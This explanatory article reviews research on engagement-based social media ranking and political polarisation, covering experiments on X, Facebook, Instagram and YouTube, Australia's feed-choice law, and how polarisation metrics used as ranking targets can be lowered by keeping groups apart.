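Rare replies could still carry a lot of weight. At the 2023 rate, one reply counts as much as 27 likes, so 7 replies count for twice as much as 93 likes. But averaging the Democrats' correlations for likes and replies with those weights gives about 0.04, far from −0.23. This check is rough, because correlations don't strictly average and X also uses signals that the study didn't record, such as clicks and viewing time, but it suggests that replies alone don't explain the whole mismatch. X may also favour some values in everyone's feed. If it promoted tradition over caring in every feed, users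 who put caring first would get a worse match whatever they replied to. Epstein and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the loop with a larger experiment.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has partly supported the reply explanation. He wrote, in a post that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke angry responses) and that X had known this. In July 2026 X gave the predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by friends. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data or definition. Since people mostly follow accounts that share their values, the change may also have shown them more posts from like-minded people.

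Models that assume people engage mostly with like-minded posts, such as Germano and colleagues', can mislead when the platform rewards replies. Rewarding likes and reposts should pull two sides apart, as in that model, but rewarding replies can bring opponents together to quarrel. Two platforms that rank by engagement could therefore divide their users in opposite ways, depending on which actions they weight most.

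### Ranking by stated preference

A platform could instead use stated preference as its proxy. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the posts they had already collected, about 18 different ones per user. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want them. The simulated feed contained the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random. A second version also subtracted half a point from any post that was hostile to its author's political opponents.

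| Average per post | Time-ordered | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted by the user (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Hostile to opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Feeling about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

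Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and partisanship that engagement ranking had added. The resulting posts were still slightly angrier and more partisan than those in the time-ordered feed, perhaps because about half of the candidate posts came from the engagement ranking.

It achieved much of this by showing fewer political posts from the opposing side. Of all the feeds, it had the smallest share of these posts and the largest share from the user's own side. Users tended to reject attacks on their own side and accept attacks on their opponents. Such attacks made up 33% of the political posts in this feed, almost the same as the 34% in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about the other side were not significantly better than with engagement ranking. Ranking posts by what users say they want could therefore make a feed calmer while strengthening its echo chamber.

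The penalty for hostility halved the share of political posts that attacked the user's opponents, to 17%, and avoided the increase in like-minded posts, without showing users fewer posts they wanted. With the penalty, a hostile post that a user wants scores 0.5, which is still more than the 0 for a post they feel indifferent about, so in practice the penalty only breaks ties. Ties are common when there are only three possible answers. A more detailed scale might show that the penalty replaced some hostile posts with ones that users liked less.

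The echo-chamber result might also change with a larger pool of posts. Users may be willing to read civil posts from their opponents, but the 18 or so posts available may have included few of these. The kind of group also matters. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and co-authors, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

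### Letting users set the weights

Several of the researchers behind the X study have also built a tool that ranks posts by users' values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had a language model score each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. Users give every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the tool adds up the weighted scores:

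$$S = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_{19} v_{19}$$

This has the same form as X's value function, except that it weights values instead of predicted actions, and the user sets the weights instead of the company. A post that strongly expresses caring, with a score of 6, gains 6 points for someone who gives caring a weight of 1 and loses 6 for someone who gives it a weight of −1.

In a first test, 141 X users saw two versions of their own For You feed side by side, one in X's order and one that the tool had ranked by a value that mattered to them. They correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Everyone recognised the feed that favoured protecting nature, but people did no better than chance with the one that favoured not upsetting others.

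In a second test, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. They found the resulting feeds harder to recognise when the feeds combined several values. The new order was almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's τ (tau), another measure of rank correlation, was 0.06, which means any two posts were in the same order in both feeds only about 53% of the time.

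These tests show that the controls work, but people can recognise a feed without preferring it. The tool also chose only from posts that X's algorithm had already selected. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around values could create "value echo chambers", but also speculated that many people care about seeing a variety of views.

### How far to trust what people say

What people say they want may be an idealised version of what they enjoy. Someone might ask for more science and then scroll past it, so economists have traditionally put more trust in what people do than in what they say. This objection is weaker for Milli and colleagues' study because participants judged particular posts they had just read. They also accepted many attacks on their political opponents, which people trying to look good would probably have rejected.

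General values are more open to the objection. Someone who cares deeply about nature may use X for football jokes, and a feed full of nature posts would serve them badly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that people's values may differ from what they want in a feed, though users who set their own sliders often chose weights that matched their values.

Stated preference would also be harder to use on a live platform than in a simulation. Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' actual answers, whereas a platform has to rely mostly on predicted answers, which may match the real ones only weakly. Publishers had no reason to influence the answers in these studies, but if the answers decided who got views, some would learn to write posts that people approve of in a survey but regret reading. One remedy is to keep using engagement but interpret it using surveys. In 2021, Milli and co-authors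 proposed a method that counts an action only to the extent that it predicts what users say they value.

Both studies describe versions of the feed that X has since changed, and both depend on volunteers willing to install a browser extension. Neither followed people's attitudes over time. Milli and colleagues asked people how a post made them feel about the other side immediately after they read it, and that feeling may fade within the hour. To find out whether the feed changes attitudes, researchers have to assign people to different feeds and question them weeks later, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*.

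## Experiments that switch engagement ranking on or off

The largest experiments that assigned people to different feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American presidential election. Academics designed them with Facebook, now Meta, whose staff changed the participants' feeds. The first results, published in 2023, surprised many people who blamed the ranking for political division.

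### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) studied about 23,400 Facebook users and 21,400 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December 2020, a randomly chosen part of each group got a time-ordered feed while the rest kept the usual ranking.

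People with the time-ordered feed spent less time on the platforms. Facebook participants who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time there each day than the average American user, because keen users are more likely to volunteer. Those with the time-ordered feed spent 37% more than the average user, so removing the ranking cut time spent by about a fifth. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84% more, a cut of about a ninth.

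On Facebook, people with the time-ordered feed saw almost 50% fewer uncivil posts, which were already rare, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But they also saw about 15% more political content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's quality adjustments may have been limiting how often those sources appeared in the ranked feed.

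Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

Nyhan and co-authors (2023) tested isolation more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Over the same three months, they reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources fell from about 54% of what people saw to 36%, and sources from the other side rose from about 21% to 28%. People also saw less uncivil language. Eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's views were, did not detectably change.

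So people became less isolated from their opponents without coming to like them any more or less. But the treated feeds still contained more content from like-minded sources than from opposing ones, and most posts in any Facebook feed aren't about politics. The experiment therefore tested a moderate reduction in isolation rather than a fully mixed feed.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and co-authors pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced views of untrustworthy news. Guess and co-authors therefore compared the time-ordered feed partly with a version of Facebook's ranking that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

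### Turning X's ranking on as well as off

The time-ordered feed experiment removed the ranking for people who had used it for years. If the ranking had already changed their views in a lasting way, removing it would have no visible effect. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked For You feed, which was the default, and the time-ordered Following feed. Researchers could therefore run an experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one feed or the other. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month, 76% of whom were already using the ranked feed and 24% the time-ordered one. The researchers assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds for an average of seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed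 the survey at the end.

The researchers in effect ran two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the time-ordered feed, they compared those who had to switch with those who had to stay. They did the same for the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the average effect of each switch in standard deviations. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

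| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
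| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Among participants who switched to the ranked feed, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. These shifts are modest, but large for changing one setting in one app for seven weeks.

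Switching the ranking on raised the combined measure of attitudes by about 0.12, but switching it off did not lower the measure by a similar amount. Instead, the measure rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of only about 0.04 either way, based on the p-value that Gauthier and colleagues report. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

Affective polarisation, which the researchers measured with feeling thermometers for the two parties, did not change in either direction. The political shift seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

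The ranked feed raised engagement, but people reported being neither more nor less satisfied with their lives. If well-being is the true reward, this is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because well-being didn't measurably fall. The result still bears on whether engagement is a good proxy, since the extra engagement brought no measurable gain in well-being.

### What the ranking put in people's feeds

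Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The biggest political difference was in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the time-ordered feeds and 11% in the ranked ones. The share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. Conservative posts rose from 31% to 34% of political posts. The ranked posts averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 for the time-ordered ones, as one would expect from a system that rewards engagement.

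Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' time-ordered feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. X's ranking changed little for Republicans and independents but made Democrats slightly less isolated from conservatives, which fits what Milli and colleagues found on X a few months earlier. But in both groups, X boosted posts by activists on the user's own side more than posts by activists on the other side.

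The three-point rise in conservative posts looks too small to explain the change in attitudes by itself, and the loss of news reports may have mattered as much. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, thought that more radical voices fill the space when the ranking pushes traditional media out. The experiment switched everything at once, so it cannot separate the effect of fewer news reports from the effect of more activists.

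The experiment also can't show why X favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the system promotes whatever is most engaging, which in that setting was conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform's owner can also influence the ranking. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, which is a reason not to attribute the bias entirely to him. Ranking by engagement might favour the left on another platform or in another country.

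### How newly followed accounts could outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because people start following accounts that the ranked feed shows them. Suppose Ana follows 40 accounts that together post 80 times a day. The ranked feed shows her posts from two activists who each post 20 times a day, and she follows both. When she goes back to the time-ordered feed, she still follows them, and their posts make up a third of it.

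The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed were following at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed. Those who switched were no more likely to follow liberal accounts than those who stayed. People who switched the ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

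The researchers then compared what participants' time-ordered feeds contained, or would have contained if opened. The time-ordered feeds of participants who spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts and 28% more by conservative activists than those of participants who stayed on the time-ordered feed. These figures come from a small group, since only 599 people in the whole study ran the extension at the end.

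The evidence is still indirect because nobody in the study switched the ranking on and then off again. The argument combines results from people who had just started using the ranked feed with results from others who had used it for an unknown time before leaving it. A more direct test would move users of the time-ordered feed to the ranked feed for seven weeks, move half of them back, and question everyone again after another seven weeks. If the explanation is right, both halves should still differ from people who never switched, and the difference should shrink among those who agree to unfollow the accounts they had newly followed.

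The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the two groups of users. Choosing the time-ordered feed took some effort in 2023 because it was not the default, and the people who had done so were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these traits and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who seek out the time-ordered setting may like to be in control and might react unusually to a change of feed.

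### YouTube, filter bubbles and automated accounts

YouTube viewers rely heavily on recommendations, and critics have long accused the site of trapping people in filter bubbles, where they see only what they agree with. Several researchers have used automated accounts that watch videos according to a script to separate what the recommender offers from what people would have chosen anyway.

Haroon and co-authors (2023) trained 100,000 such accounts to look like viewers with different politics. YouTube recommended partisan accounts mostly videos that matched their politics, along with some moderate and opposing ones. For right-leaning accounts, the share of matching videos grew as they followed successive recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, made up at most 2.5% of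 recommendations, although over a third of the accounts came across at least one.

Hosseinmardi and co-authors (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their automated accounts first copied the viewing histories of real people. Some then kept copying those people's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was greatest for accounts modelled on the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When an account switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer.

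Both results can be true because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose 80% of the political videos a viewer picks are right-wing, and 60% of the political videos YouTube recommends to them are. The recommendations mostly match the viewer's politics, as in Haroon and co-authors' study, but are less one-sided than the viewer's own choices, as in Hosseinmardi and co-authors'. This evidence suggests that YouTube maintains much of the isolation viewers choose but generally doesn't add to it. Both studies took place after the site began demoting borderline videos in 2019, so they don't establish what it did before then.

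In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and co-authors (2025) studied real people because automated accounts have no opinions to change and cannot dislike anyone. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they varied the recommendations on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Some participants got balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, and in one experiment the videos grew steadily more extreme.

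The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on policy views. This is good evidence that a single session in a filter bubble does not transform people's opinions, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing. The researchers imposed the bubble, so their results don't show how often YouTube creates one. The main outcome was opinion on policy, not dislike of opponents. The researchers also warn that academic experiments of a practical size may be unable to detect the small effects that are most plausible.

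### Explaining the null results

An experiment may find no effect because it was too short. Party loyalty and feelings about opponents form over many years, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that a few weeks may not be enough to shift them. Views on current events are less settled, and they did shift in seven weeks. But short duration can't fully explain the lack of effect on feelings about opponents, because those feelings changed within days in experiments that re-ranked feeds specifically to alter how much hostility people saw.

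The experiments may also have treated the wrong unit. Each one changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends, and the journalists and politicians they followed, kept the old ranking. The gradual change in what people post that Clementson describes would therefore affect both treated and untreated participants. This objection applies to every experiment in this section, including the ones that found effects. To answer it, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once, which nobody has done on a large platform.

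The ranking may also have changed people's views before the experiment began. This explanation has the best direct support, because X's ranking changed people's views when it was new to them, and removing it did not change them back. It would explain why Guess and co-authors found no effect on Facebook, where most people had used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation, whereas turning off the ranking in 2020 did not, perhaps because only the people who left stopped seeing the accounts they had come to follow. This comparison is loose, since leaving Facebook changes much besides politics.

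When people on X switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one, their views on Trump and Ukraine shifted but their affective polarisation stayed flat. They had probably used the ranked feed before, because it was the default, and may already have absorbed some of its effect. But the shift in their views shows that the ranking could still influence them, so earlier exposure does not explain why their polarisation stayed flat.

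The simplest remaining explanation is that ordinary engagement ranking has little effect on how individuals feel about the other party. This is now the most likely explanation for effects over a few months. The estimates, which come from large samples, are close to zero on Facebook, on Instagram, and on X whether ranking was switched on or off. The small immediate effect that Milli and colleagues found is compatible with this explanation, since it may not have lasted. These experiments don't rule out harm that builds up over years or spreads through what everybody posts.

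### Australia's choice of feeds

Lawmakers have taken up time-ordered and unranked feeds as a remedy. In September 2026 the Australian government announced a plan called "My Feed, My Way". According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms would have to send new and existing users a notification offering them a choice of default feed. Users could opt in to recommended posts, or opt out and see the friends and creators they follow. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, described the plan as a switch to chronological defaults, which would be a stronger measure than the government proposed.

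In April, the Greens' *Greens to take on big tech as Government's social media ban fails* (2026) announced a bill that would make algorithmic feeds opt-in, and so off by default. Rintoul's *Social media laws* reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, rejected that approach. According to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026), most experts would have preferred it.

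The draft law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), did not spell out a choice of feed. It let the minister require "user empowerment tools", which could include control over the kind of content a service recommends, and Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) noted that the choice of feed would have to come through this power. Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026 after the government struck a deal with the Greens, who secured fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) reported that users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds, so the law still stops short of the default that the Greens had proposed. The September draft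 gave platforms a year after royal assent before the new duty applies. On that timetable, they would not have to change anything until late 2027.

For Australians who already use a ranked feed, the closest guide to the effects of switching it off is the group that did so in the X experiment. These Australians would probably spend somewhat less time on the app and see more posts from news organisations, if they follow any. Their political views and feelings about other parties would change little, at least in the first few months. They would keep following the accounts that the ranking had led them to follow.

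New users might benefit more from an unranked feed, because they could avoid the ranking's influence from the start. The X experiment is only indirect evidence for this, since all its participants were active users who already followed people. Someone who has just joined follows nobody, so an unranked feed would be empty. If the platform suggests accounts during sign-up, a recommender will still shape the feed for as long as the user follows those accounts.

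The outcome also depends on how many people opt out. About a quarter of the X users in the study had found and chosen the time-ordered feed on their own. A notification would presumably persuade more people to switch, but someone in a hurry may tap whichever option closes it fastest. An expert quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* argued that making the safer setting the default matters far more than an opt-out button. If only a minority leave the ranked feed, publishers will keep writing for it, and people who opted out will still see those posts.

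The government also did not promise that posts from followed accounts would appear in chronological order. A platform might be able to comply by ranking those posts for engagement, but none of these experiments tested such a feed. Strict chronological order showed Facebook users more untrustworthy sources. It also gives the most space to whoever posts most often, so a publisher can get more space by posting more, without knowing what readers want.

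The law's duty concerns harmful content and conduct, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought it very unlikely to extend to risks to democracy. Reducing polarisation was not the law's main purpose. Australia could still produce the evidence that the earlier experiments lack. If platforms sent the notification to some towns several months before others, researchers could compare whole communities where many people had changed feeds at about the same time with communities not yet notified.

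## How a polarisation measure can be lowered by keeping groups apart

A platform could try to reduce division by measuring polarisation and having its ranker lower the measure. Like clicks, that measure would be a proxy objective, and the ranker could improve its score without reducing division. Often the easiest way to do so is to keep the two sides from encountering each other.

### Polarisation per minute

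Polarisation per minute, a measure invented for this example, is the number of hostile reactions between groups divided by the minutes of viewing. In an imaginary town split over a new bypass, residents spend 1,000 minutes on an app, 200 of them on contested topics, and send 20 hostile reactions to people on the other side. The score is 0.020, and the ranker could lower it in four ways.

| Change to the feed | Minutes viewed | Contested minutes | Hostile reactions | Per minute | Per contested minute |
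|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| Each side sees only its own posts | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer contested posts | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Better conversation | 1,000 | 200 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Extra agreeable videos | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

Only better conversation keeps residents discussing the bypass with their opponents and leads them to treat those opponents better, but it ranks third. Separation gets a perfect score even if each side spends its 200 minutes disparaging the other, because the measure counts only reactions between groups. Cutting contested posts also ranks above better conversation, although residents are just as rude in the 50 minutes that remain. The extra videos halve the score without preventing any insults, and the platform can sell more advertising beside them.

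A ranker can separate groups without any planning. Only posts from the other side can draw hostile reactions between groups, so a ranker that demotes posts likely to draw such reactions will demote the other side's posts and not those from the user's own side.

Dividing by contested minutes instead removes the reward for changing the subject or adding agreeable videos, but keeping the groups apart still gives a score of 0. If the platform divided by the number of times people see a post from the other side, a ranker could still score 0 by showing each resident a few of their opponents' notices about lost cats. A ratio like this works only when combined with a minimum amount of contact on contested topics.

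Separation might be what the platform wants if its aim is fewer insults. If the aim is for residents to dislike each other less, separation is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only if they end up disliking each other more than they did with the original feed. That can happen, judging by a study in Bosnia and Herzegovina that the researcher Jonathan Stray described in an interview, *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021). People asked to stay off Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance ended up more polarised than those who stayed on, apparently because the people they knew offline were so alike.

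The closest real proposal is the "polarization footprint", a measure of how much platforms drive division between identity groups. Tech and Social Cohesion's *How Polarizing Is Your Feed?* suggests printing it on a label, like a food score, or taxing platforms on it. A tax would give platforms a reason to seek the cheapest way to lower their footprint.

### What researchers measure

Many models of opinion use variance. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, define polarisation as

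$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar z)^2$$

where $z_i$ is person $i$'s opinion on one issue, from −1 to 1, and $\bar z$ is the average opinion. $P$ is 0 when everyone agrees and $n$ when half the people are at each extreme. It measures ideological polarisation, so it leaves out dislike, and because it takes one issue at a time it also leaves out sorting across issues.

A ranker could lower $P$ by driving people away. If 80 people have an opinion of 0 and ten are at each extreme, $P$ is 20. If those 20 people leave for another app, $P$ falls to 0 even though nobody has changed their mind.

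A ranking system could also lower the polarisation measure $P$ by moving people's opinions, with or without reconciling them. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) trained a simulated recommender to depolarise its users. The spread of beliefs shrank dramatically, but most users were still in two camps, now closer together at around −0.25 and 0.25, with a smaller cluster at 0. The recommender would have gained little by moving people closer once mildly left-leaning or right-leaning posts appealed to them.

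A second measure, disagreement, looks at who is in contact with whom:

$$D = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2$$

Here the link weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much two people, $i$ and $j$, interact. Two people with opposite opinions add nothing to $D$ if they never interact, so a ranker can lower $D$ by weakening the links between people who disagree. Isolating people from those they disagree with lowers $D$ more directly than it lowers any of the other measures.

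Some researchers measure what people read instead. D'Ignazi and colleagues calculated the average political position of the articles that right-leaning people clicked, did the same for left-leaning people, and took the difference. A ranker could reduce this difference to zero by offering everyone only centrist articles, whatever people thought of those articles.

The variance of predicted ratings is even further from people's opinions. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2019), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, define it for a recommender with $d$ items as

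$$R = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance, across users, of the ratings that the system predicts for item $j$. They tested it on 1,000 users and 1,000 films, with ratings on a five-point scale. The users had rated 11% of the possible combinations, and a model predicted the rest.

The researchers then added ten artificial users, with ratings chosen to lower $R$, which fell from 0.55 to 0.29 although no real user had changed a rating. Real ratings of the film *Patch Adams* had peaks at 2 and 4, so the audience was divided. With the artificial users added, the predicted ratings had only one peak.

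A platform might be able to lower $R$ without artificial users. Two versions of the model had nearly the same average error, 0.87 and 0.90 points, but their values of $R$ were 0.2 and 0.55. Switching from the second version to the first would cut measured polarisation by more than half. But Rastegarpanah and colleagues wanted to change what the system recommends, and their artificial users changed the top recommendation for 84% of real users. They also warn that $R$ can be too low, because a system that predicts the same tastes for everyone may make people more alike.

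The feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate their own side and the other side, comes closest to what most people mean by division. Separation alone doesn't lower the gap between the two ratings, because people who never meet their opponents can still say they detest them. But the gap can shrink while dislike grows, for example if someone's rating of their own side falls from 80 to 60 and their rating of the other side falls from 25 to 15.

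The result also depends on who answers the survey. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop about recommenders, notes that some kinds of people are less likely to respond to surveys, and that frequent surveys discourage people from responding. Suppose half of a platform's users have a gap of 70 and half have a gap of 30, for an average of 50. If 15% of the users with the larger gap stop answering, the average falls by 1.6 points to 48.4. That drop is about as large as the 1.5-point shift on the thermometer scale that *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) found after re-ranking people's feeds.

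### An administrator who reduces disagreement

Chitra and Musco's model shows how lowering one of these measures can raise another. They published a version of the paper in 2020 as *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization*. It builds on the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which each person has a fixed innate opinion $s_i$ and an expressed opinion $z_i$. People repeatedly update the opinion they express to an average of their innate opinion and their contacts' expressed opinions:

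$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Once opinions have settled, a network administrator, who represents the platform, changes the weights to make disagreement as small as possible:

$$\min_{W} \; \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2$$

People's opinions then adjust to the new weights, the administrator changes the weights again, and the cycle repeats. Each person's total weight must stay the same, so nobody uses the platform less. A second limit, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), caps the overall change as a fraction of the original weights. Chitra and Musco assume that the administrator wants less disagreement because people engage more with views they share, but the mathematics is the same if the aim is to reduce division.

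In this example, five people have an innate opinion of 1 and five have an innate opinion of −1. Each person starts with a link weight of 3 to their own side and 1 to the other. The table shows where opinions settle as the administrator moves weight from links between the sides to links within them.

| Weight on the other side | Expressed opinions | Disagreement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.33 | 2.22 | 1.11 |
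| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 1.39 | 6.94 |
| 0 | ±1 | 0 | 10 |

When the administrator halves the weight on the other side, disagreement at first falls from 2.22 to 1.11, because opinions are still at ±0.33. With less contact to moderate them, people's opinions then move out to ±0.50, and disagreement rises to 2.50, higher than at the start. If the administrator cuts all contact, disagreement falls to zero and polarisation reaches its maximum. In this example, a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.43$ is enough to allow cutting all contact.

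For two groups of $n$ people with opposite innate opinions, Chitra and Musco derive

$$P = \frac{2n}{(1 + 2nq)^2}$$

where $q$ is the weight of each link between the groups. Links within a group don't appear in the formula at all. They prove a similar result for random networks and call the situation "fragile consensus": a few links between groups can hold opinions close together, so losing some of them can push opinions far apart.

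They also ran the model on two real networks: 548 Twitter users discussing the 2013 Delhi election and 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, polarisation rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and about 700-fold on the Reddit one. On Reddit, disagreement also rose when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.7, so the administrator failed at its own goal, as in the second row of the table.

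The 700-fold rise is less alarming than it sounds. Polarisation among 556 people cannot exceed 556, so it must have started below about 0.8. The typical user would then have been within 0.04 of the average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. People in a politics forum are unlikely to have agreed so closely. The researchers estimated each user's opinion by averaging software-generated sentiment scores for their posts, which may have hidden real differences. They then used the model to calculate innate opinions from these estimates, so the experiment does not test whether the model describes people correctly.

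The paper also wrongly claims that users' updating maximises the sum of polarisation and disagreement, and concludes from this that an administrator who lowers disagreement should push polarisation up. In the ten-person example, opinions settle where the sum is 3.3, but opinions of ±1 with the same links would give 30. The error affects the paper's intuitive explanation, not the formula above or the simulations.

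The model's most important assumption is that contact always draws people together. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation assumed the opposite, that posts from the other side harden people's views, in which case separation would reduce polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, finds that personalisation tends to increase polarisation but that the outcome depends on both the algorithm and how opinions change. The 2020 Facebook experiment that cut like-minded sources found no detectable effect on attitudes in either direction. The model is therefore good evidence that disagreement is a dangerous target, but it can't reliably show how much real feeds polarise people.

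As a remedy, Chitra and Musco propose adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the quantity the administrator minimises. The penalty is smallest when people spread their attention evenly, so it discourages the administrator from concentrating people's links on a few like-minded contacts. With the penalty, polarisation on the two networks rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%.

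### Stray's case for including polarisation anyway

Stray (2021) argues in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* that platforms may have to put a polarisation measure in the ranking formula despite such risks. Stray's premise, as explained to Hendrix, is that no ranking is neutral and that whatever a platform leaves out of the formula is "left up to chance". Some activists and politicians appeal to division because it gets people involved in politics. A ranker that rewards engagement could learn the same tactic from its data, but a polarisation term would penalise the ranker for using it.

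Stray considers gentler remedies first. Showing people more of the other side can backfire if what they see is hostile, so a platform could show them only the other side's civil posts, using software like that already used to detect bullying. But Stray doubts that any specific proposal will work everywhere, because conflicts differ between countries and nobody outside the companies knows of a test at full scale. Stray therefore recommends that platforms begin by monitoring polarisation, for instance with a feeling thermometer, and use the results to judge new features. Later they might train models to predict how showing a post to a particular person affects polarisation, and rank posts by those predictions. Stray called this "kind of a scary thought". The abstract of the published version, *Designing recommender systems to depolarize*, also warns that using any metric as a target may do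 harm.

Whether the benefit outweighs that harm depends more on the choice of measure than on its weight. Suppose the bypass feed produces 100 points of engagement, separation raises that to 102 because people enjoy agreeable posts, and better conversation lowers it to 96. If the platform subtracts a penalty for polarisation per minute, separation scores highest at any weight, since it has the highest engagement and the lowest penalty. If the platform instead penalises the thermometer gap, which separation leaves at 55 and better conversation reduces to 50, better conversation scores highest once the penalty for each point of the gap exceeds 1.2 points of engagement.

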